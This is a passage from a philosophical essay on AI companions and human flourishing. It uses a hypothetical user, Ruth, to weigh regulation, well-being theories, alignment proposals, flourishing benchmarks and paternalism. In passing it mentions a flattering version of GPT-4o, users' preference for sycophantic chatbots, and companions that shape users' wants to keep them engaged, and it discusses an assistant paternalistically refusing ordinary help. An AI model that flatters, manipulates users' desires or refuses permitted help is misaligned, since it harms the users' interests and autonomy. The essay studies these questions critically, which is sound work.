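American courts have mostly approached the subject through injury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million, as 张 reports. According to testimony, she used social media for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. She said that filters and recommended content had fed her anxieties about her appearance, and she later developed body dysmorphia and depression. Her lawyers attacked the platforms' design as well as the content other users had posted. They also produced a 2015 Meta document that discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them.

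The design was part of the wrong in this case, but the claim depended on harm that doctors and witnesses could describe. That standard is demanding, but defensible when a court is ordering a company to pay. It doesn't help Ruth, because she is healthy in all four versions of her life and could hardly ask a jury to value a place in an amateur quartet. In the version where the companion has changed her wants, she wouldn't sue.

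The European Union has also acted under an existing law, the Digital Services Act. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users, so the Commission didn't have to show that TikTok had injured a particular person.

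Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must tell users that it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

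The law thus mainly addresses deception and severe harm, both of which the short list already prohibits in some form. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The enacted law does very little for Ruth, an adult who knows that her companion is a machine. The European proposal would give her more, because it would let her switch off any feature that simulates a relationship to keep her talking, but she likes that feature and would leave it on.

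### A service that breaks none of the rules

Suppose the companion's makers adopt all these rules. The companion asks Ruth how much time she wants to spend with it and never goes over. It explains how it chooses its suggestions and drops any method she dislikes. It doesn't flatter her or pretend to be human. Before she spends the money she saved for the instrument-making course, it reminds her what the money was for. It also has the viola serviced every year, so she can start playing again whenever she likes.

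Every few months it shows her how her tastes have changed since she signed up, and offers to help her reverse any change she regrets. She takes the summary to her brother's house, leaves the companion at home, and thinks for a week before deciding to carry on. After three years, she no longer plays and hardly sees anyone, and she says she has never been more content.

A regulator inspecting this service would find no compulsion, no manipulation and an off switch that works. Stoljar would find no oppressive idea about women among Ruth's reasons. Defenders of the service could add that it has treated Ruth better than most things that change people, since it regularly reports how it is affecting her character, and few people get such reports about their job or marriage. They may be right that she has nothing to complain about.

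Her brother might still think she has given up too much, but he can't object to how it happened. If he wants to persuade her, he will have to tell her what was better about her old life.

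## Judging the outcome by a standard of a good life

Ruth's brother might bring up the people she used to see and tell her that everybody, including her, needs friends who sometimes disagree with them, or that making music is better than being entertained. He would then be judging her life by an outside standard, which applies to a person whether or not she accepts it. Such a standard can condemn a life that satisfies all of Ruth's present wants and came about by fair means. But he has to say what the standard is and where it comes from, and she can ask what gives him, or the makers of her companion, the authority to apply it.

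### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill looks for a standard of this kind within pleasure itself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he agrees with Bentham that pleasure is the only thing good as an end, but he ranks pleasures by quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he relies on the judgment of people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the better pleasure. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts. If they disagree, Mill accepts the majority's judgment.

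Mill has no doubt that people who can enjoy both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their intellect, feelings and imagination. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". The fool might disagree, but Mill discounts his opinion because he knows only his own side of the question.

In the changed-wants version of her life, however, Ruth has tried both music and the companion, and prefers the companion. Mill's answer is that people who devote themselves to lower pleasures have usually already lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies if someone's work and company give her no chance to use it. Ruth would then be a poor judge, because she remembers rehearsals but can no longer enjoy them. The passage fits the shrunken-aims version even better, since in that version she had nobody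 to play with for years before she lost interest.

This answer can make Mill's view impossible to refute. If preferring the companion proves that a person has lost the capacity for music, nobody's verdict could count against music. We would need separate evidence that the judges can still enjoy both. For example, a researcher could find amateur musicians who have used a companion for months and still love playing, and ask which they would give up. They might not answer as Mill expects, but a researcher could question them, unlike the ideal adviser, who is imaginary and has to appreciate every possible life at once.

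Mill can easily explain regretted use, because he accepts that people often choose a nearer pleasure they know to be less valuable. The chosen illusion is harder for him, because Ruth seems to enjoy the pleasures he ranks highest in the simulated quartet, and if only pleasure counts, it is hard to see what he could object to. Some readers doubt that Mill was really a hedonist. Saunders (2010) notes that others have read him as a desire theorist or a perfectionist, and thinks Mill agreed with Bentham about pleasure in words only.

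### Objective lists and perfectionism

An objective-list theorist can object to the illusion directly. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests listing loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. The simulated quartet gives Ruth pleasure, but her colleagues and fame aren't real, and she doesn't know where she is. In the case of regretted use, she loses an achievement and three friends. In the case of shrunken aims, she loses most of her close company.

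The verdict on changed wants is less certain than it looks, because pleasure is also on the list. Ruth has lost friends and gained a great deal of enjoyment. To conclude that she is worse off, we need to know how much enjoyment makes up for losing a friend, and a list of goods doesn't give their relative weights.

Perfectionists also hold that some things are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them, but many of them explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two versions. In the first, which goes back to Aristotle, a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as reason. Its defenders need an account of human nature that picks out the right capacities, and critics doubt that there is one. Defenders of the second version hold that a good life realises certain goods, such as friendship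 and understanding. They don't appeal to human nature, so they have to explain in some other way why those goods count and others don't.

Perfectionism needn't require one way of life or the greatest possible achievement. People have different talents, and it may be impossible to rank a life rich in friendship against one rich in understanding. On a modest version, a successful life needs only enough friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. Ruth could meet that standard by going to concerts with her brother, even if she never played her viola again. But perfectionists rule out some ways of living "even if they are fully embraced", and a life spent almost entirely with an agreeable machine is probably one of them.

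Under the version based on human nature, the judgment of the chosen illusion depends on what Ruth does in the machine. If the machine feeds her ready-made experiences, she develops nothing. If it works more like a flight simulator, she really decides how to phrase a passage and gets better at it. A perfectionist could then count her musicianship as real, though she has still lost touch with the world and everyone in it.

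Perfectionism also has an elitist history. Nietzsche thought that the excellence of a few great men gave life its value and that the rest of humanity counted for nothing. A milder version gives every life some weight but counts greater achievements for more. An AI company that adopted it might give a gifted soloist better help than a bookkeeper who plays in an amateur quartet. Perfectionists can avoid this by caring equally about everyone's development, but they have to add that principle because it doesn't follow from the idea of excellence.

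### What Ruth is able to do

Martha Nussbaum's standard is less demanding. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten capabilities that governments should secure for everyone up to a minimum level. They are life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of one's senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason (the ability to form and revise a plan of life), affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's surroundings. The standard concerns what people can do, and they decide whether to do it. A person with plenty of food may fast, which is different from starving, and a person with time to play may choose to work instead.

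This standard condemns the chosen illusion most clearly. Inside the machine, Ruth can't revise her plan of life or see her brother, because she doesn't know there is a choice to make. She gave up these capabilities voluntarily, but respect for people's choices is a weak defence of a choice that ends their ability to choose. If the company woke her every two years to decide again, she would regain part of that ability.

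Regretted use is a much less serious failure by this standard. Ruth finds it hard to stop watching, but she can still plan her life, see people and play music. Shrunken aims may not count as a failure at all, because she could take a weekend class or phone her brother, even though she doesn't.

Whether a change in wants involves a loss of capability depends on what we mean by "able". Nussbaum distinguishes a person's inner readiness to do something from circumstances that allow it, and a full capability requires both. Ruth's circumstances are excellent if the companion has kept her viola in repair and her brother still answers the phone. Her readiness is harder to judge. If she could grow close to people again after a month among them, she has lost nothing on Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. But if three years of undemanding company have left her unable to form attachments, she has lost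 one of them, even if she doesn't miss it. So we can investigate whether she has lost a capability without asking which life she prefers.

If Ruth could have close friends but chooses not to, her brother has no grounds for complaint under Nussbaum's standard, though he may still think she is wasting her life. Nussbaum designed the list as a basis for politics among people who disagree about how to live, so she can accept that it doesn't settle disagreements within families.

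### Beyond "not unsafe"

Some AI researchers have begun to argue that models need a standard of this sort. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at universities and at AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, Morten Kringelbach, studied wanting and liking with Berridge. They describe a model's possible behaviour as a landscape in which safety training raises hills around the dangerous places, so that the model moves away from them. This leaves a wide middle region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", with nothing to draw the model towards what is good for its users. Laukkonen and colleagues want training to add attractors, states towards which a system tends to move, that correspond to people living well.

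The argument for going beyond safety seems right about Ruth's assistant, which can send recipes for years without leaving the middle region. It is less clear where the attractors should be. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose between hedonist, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories, because they think a good life involves all four kinds of value. They want each user or community to set the standard. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A person who just wants her instructions followed can choose that.

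When Ruth writes such a standard, it records what she wants for her life as a whole, so it isn't an outside standard yet. It would help her a great deal with the videos. It becomes an outside standard only if her wants later change and the companion holds her to what she wrote, as the wife of Parfit's nobleman might hold him to his youthful ideals. If Ruth may rewrite it whenever she likes, it will come to fit her new life. When a community writes the standard, it is an outside one from the start for any member who disagrees.

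Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest standards that don't come from the user. Organisations could anchor their models to values that recur in many cultures, such as being able to form relationships, exercise agency and make sense of one's life. They also propose judging an assistant by whether its users become more autonomous and skilled rather than dependent on it. Both standards are mild, but they give the companion a reason, independent of what Ruth wrote, to treat her isolation as a problem.

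### Norms for a job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for the AI's conduct rather than for the user's life. They argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, as doctors and teachers do, and that everyone affected should have a say in those norms. By this standard, a tutor who does a pupil's homework is a bad tutor even if the pupil is delighted.

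They think developers already train models this way without admitting it. The people paid to compare a model's replies mostly judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, not which they would enjoy, so their answers are evidence about what makes a good assistant. A user's thumbs-up, by contrast, may show only that she liked the reply, which helps explain what went wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

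Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal general assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, which sometimes matter more than the requests themselves. It lets those values change in acceptable ways, including by drift, without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to help her harm them.

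Much of this would improve Ruth's life, but a lot depends on what counts as "acceptable". Her tastes drifted, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. It is also unclear whether her companion is meant to be an entertainer, which succeeds when she stays in and enjoys herself, or a friend, which ought to ask after her brother. The norms of older professions rest on ideas about what is good for people, since nobody would blame the tutor if learning didn't matter. Role norms are therefore external standards too, but each covers only one part of life. People may find it easier to agree on what a companion should do than on how Ruth should live.

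### Measuring flourishing

Researchers who want an AI to promote good lives also need a way to tell whether it does. Many start from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five things that nearly everyone wants and values for their own sake: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. He added financial stability as a means of keeping the other five. The Global Flourishing Study is using this approach to follow about 200,000 people in 22 countries.

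People rate themselves on domains they didn't choose. One question is whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want them to be. After three years with her companion, Ruth wants hardly any human company and has hardly any, so she could truthfully give herself full marks. She could do the same after her aims have shrunk. A questionnaire that covers all the right parts of life may still miss a loss if people score each part by their present wants.

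In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) would therefore combine self-reports with behavioural and administrative records to measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Their proposed "Return on Flourishing" compares how people do with an AI system and how they would have done without it, then weighs the difference against the system's costs and risks. Safeguards would prevent a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. Records would show that Ruth never sees anyone, but somebody would have to decide how many visits from a brother are enough. Ruan and colleagues haven't yet tested the method and warn against treating it as a ready-made reward function for an AI.

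Other researchers score the AI's answers. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put up to 1,229 questions to 28 models. Some questions had correct answers, and others asked for advice about realistic situations. Language models acting as experts judged the advice on every dimension of flourishing it was relevant to, so an answer about money might also be scored for character. The seven dimensions were VanderWeele's six plus faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not as a part of it, but Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research and included faith as a separate dimension.

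The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is the seventh root of their product. The best model scored 72. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66, and a zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. If we scored lives this way, great happiness could not fully make up for having no friends. Many people would agree with that, but a hedonist wouldn't, so even the choice of average involves a view of the good life.

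Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, show how much depends on that view. They tested 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions and scored the answers by both general and Christian criteria. Scores were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith by the Christian criteria. They conclude that the models aren't neutral, because by default they favour personal autonomy and therapeutic language over any religious commitment. They also think that many such answers gradually form a person's character. The scores support the first claim better than the second, since the judges read single answers and nobody followed the users. Ruth's companion might score well on every answer, and the test wouldn't measure their combined effect on her.

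### Goods that leave a person cold

Even a perfect measure would face the objection that something can't be good for Ruth if it could never move her. In an influential 1986 version of this objection, Peter Railton, who imagined the traveller craving milk, wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if a person's good could fail to engage him in any way, even when he was rational and aware. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the point with Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that work, family and faith are good for her all the same.

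Philosophers often turn Railton's thought into the resonance constraint, a strict rule that a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo thinks the rule is too strict. Babies and cats probably can't value anything in the required sense, but health and happiness are surely good for them. A person might also enjoy every day of her life without ever valuing enjoyment, and it would be odd to conclude that her life was no better than one spent staring at a wall. Fanciullo requires only that a person respond to a good with some positive feeling connected with it. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that any theory must allow some alienation from one's own good, and that sophisticated objectivists can accept a resonance constraint too.

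The weaker rule still limits what Ruth's brother can say. If the viola no longer moves her at all, making her practise would do her no good in itself. But music and his company moved her for most of her life, so he isn't imposing someone else's interests on her. He can say that she was better off when they could still move her, and ask her to come to one concert in case they still can. He couldn't say this to the other bookkeeper, who never cared for music. An outside standard is most convincing when it is applied to something the person once loved, but in those cases her own past wants would have supported the same criticism.

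### Lists that almost everyone accepts

People have argued about the good life for at least 2,500 years, and the lists above differ. Nussbaum includes contact with other species, Rice includes pleasure, and Gloo's researchers add faith. But all of them include close relationships in some form, and none mentions the viola. Someone who wants wide agreement could therefore keep the list short and its terms vague. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that some cultures reject even free thought and physical safety as general values, so the agreement won't be complete, but people also disagree about the details of bans on killing and lying.

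We can use a vague list to criticise Ruth's isolation without judging her hobbies, but the list is hard to apply. She talks to her companion every day and feels close to it, so she could say that she has a close relationship. Ruan and colleagues review writers who say this is not enough, because human friends confide in each other, build up shared experiences and make sacrifices. That seems a fair account of what Ruth has lost. But people who agreed, before AI companions existed, that relationships matter may disagree about whether a relationship with a companion counts, and an AI that applies the list will have to take a side.

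### People who knew better

Ruth might also point to cases where officials were sure they knew what was good for others. Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, where it meant to provide schools, clinics and clean water. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how planners often chose sites because they were near a road and ignored what farmers knew about the soil. Robert Heath's experiment on B-19 is another example. At the time, American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so Heath could regard changing his patient's orientation as treatment.

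The Tanzanian planners were right that clinics are good for people, but they did harm by forcing people to move and not listening to them. Avoiding force would have prevented much of that harm. In B-19's case the standard itself was wrong, and most of the relevant experts accepted it. A careful list of goods would help to prevent that kind of mistake only if the people who wrote it were wiser than those experts. Hurka (2021) notes in *Perfectionism* that a perfectionism which lists autonomy among the goods favours liberty, so an outside standard can contain a reason not to impose it.

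Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Scott when they warn against building one powerful AI to optimise outcomes for everyone, which they expect to bring a "tyranny of creator values". Any standard is dangerous when somebody can apply it to everyone at once. The planner they criticise tries to satisfy everybody's preferences, so their warning is not an argument for judging outcomes by preferences.

That danger is greater with AI than with most advisers. Ruth's brother, her old teacher and her doctor may all have views about her life, but they disagree, so she can weigh their views against each other. A company that trains one model for hundreds of millions of people can give them all the same advice, with the same mistakes. Governments can also make the advice more uniform, as in China, where the law requires generative AI to reflect "core socialist values".

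Laukkonen and colleagues want to spread this power out. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 people draft principles, then used them to train a model. They also imagine a market in which outside groups sell sets of values to run on top of a company's model, so that a parent might buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity. This would reduce the company's control, but it may not help people like Ruth. When Ibrahim's team let people briefly try three styles of chatbot, most chose the flattering one, so flattering sets of values would probably sell well in such a market.

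### Whether an AI can stand aside

The usual reply to fears about officials is that calling a life bad gives nobody the right to stop it. Ruth's neighbour can think her evenings a sad waste and say nothing. Many liberal philosophers think governments should show similar restraint and stay neutral between ideas of the good life. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* sets out Gerald Gaus's argument for neutrality, which starts from the claims that the state always acts by coercion and that coercing people needs a moral justification. Moderate perfectionists answer that a state that subsidises museums, for example, coerces people only indirectly, through taxes, and that this can be justified. Their critics also have to explain why the state may act on disputed views about justice but not on disputed views about the good life.

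Gaus's argument doesn't apply directly to Ruth's companion, because suggesting a concert coerces nobody. The neighbour's example doesn't fit well either, because he can leave Ruth alone, while the companion talks to her every evening and what it says by default affects what she comes to want. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create or narrow. Ruan argues that this could happen but doesn't measure it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier models somewhat increased people's wish for AI company, which is some evidence for it. Developers have to choose some level of friendliness.

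A designer could try to influence Ruth as little as possible, perhaps by having the companion answer only what she asks. But then it couldn't tell her about a new quartet unprompted, and it would still have to answer in some tone of voice. The designer could let Ruth choose the defaults when she signs up, which is probably the best policy for most of them. But most people never change most settings, and after a few years the companion will have influenced what she would choose. Letting profit decide isn't neutral, because the company then aims to keep Ruth at home with its product.

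So the distinction between judging and interfering defends Ruth against anyone who wants to stop her, but it is a weaker defense for the designer, because some version of the companion has to go on sale. If Ruth would be content with either of two versions, but would have friends with only one of them, the company can't use her contentment to decide which to build. The designer's own view of what is good for people will influence the choice, even if nobody states it.

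### Refusing, reminding and saying nothing

If the company builds the version with friends, critics may call it paternalism. On Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, someone acts paternalistically towards a person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, because he thinks this will make her better off. A companion that only stops suggesting evenings in doesn't interfere with Ruth's liberty or autonomy, because she can still stay in whenever she likes and had no right to its encouragement.

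Refusing to help is harder to classify, but Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that it can be paternalistic. If a friend asks for help with some shelves and you refuse because you think he should learn to manage by himself, you have substituted your judgment about his life for his own. An assistant that refused to send Ruth a recipe so that she would phone her brother for one would be doing the same thing, and most people would find it insufferable.

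The company's engineers may refuse to build the simulated quartet because they don't want to spend their lives making it. That isn't paternalism, since they aren't acting for Ruth's good. If they refuse for her sake, she can still go to another company, provided there is one. But when only two or three companies can build a product, their refusals limit people's lives almost as a ban would, and Ruth could reasonably demand a better justification than their opinion of how she should live.

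Even a gentle default can become paternalistic if it is secret. Suppose the companion makes evenings at home sound dull because its makers think she should see more people. She might be better off, but the companion would be managing her without her knowledge. If the makers tell her that the companion will sometimes encourage her to see people, and let her switch this off, she can accept or refuse the encouragement.

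Ruth might ask the companion whether it thinks she has let her life get too small. If it has no view of what is good for people, it can only say that this is for her to decide, and she will probably take that as a no. If it does have such a view, it can say that it thinks she would be better off seeing her brother and explain why, which would not be paternalistic because she asked.
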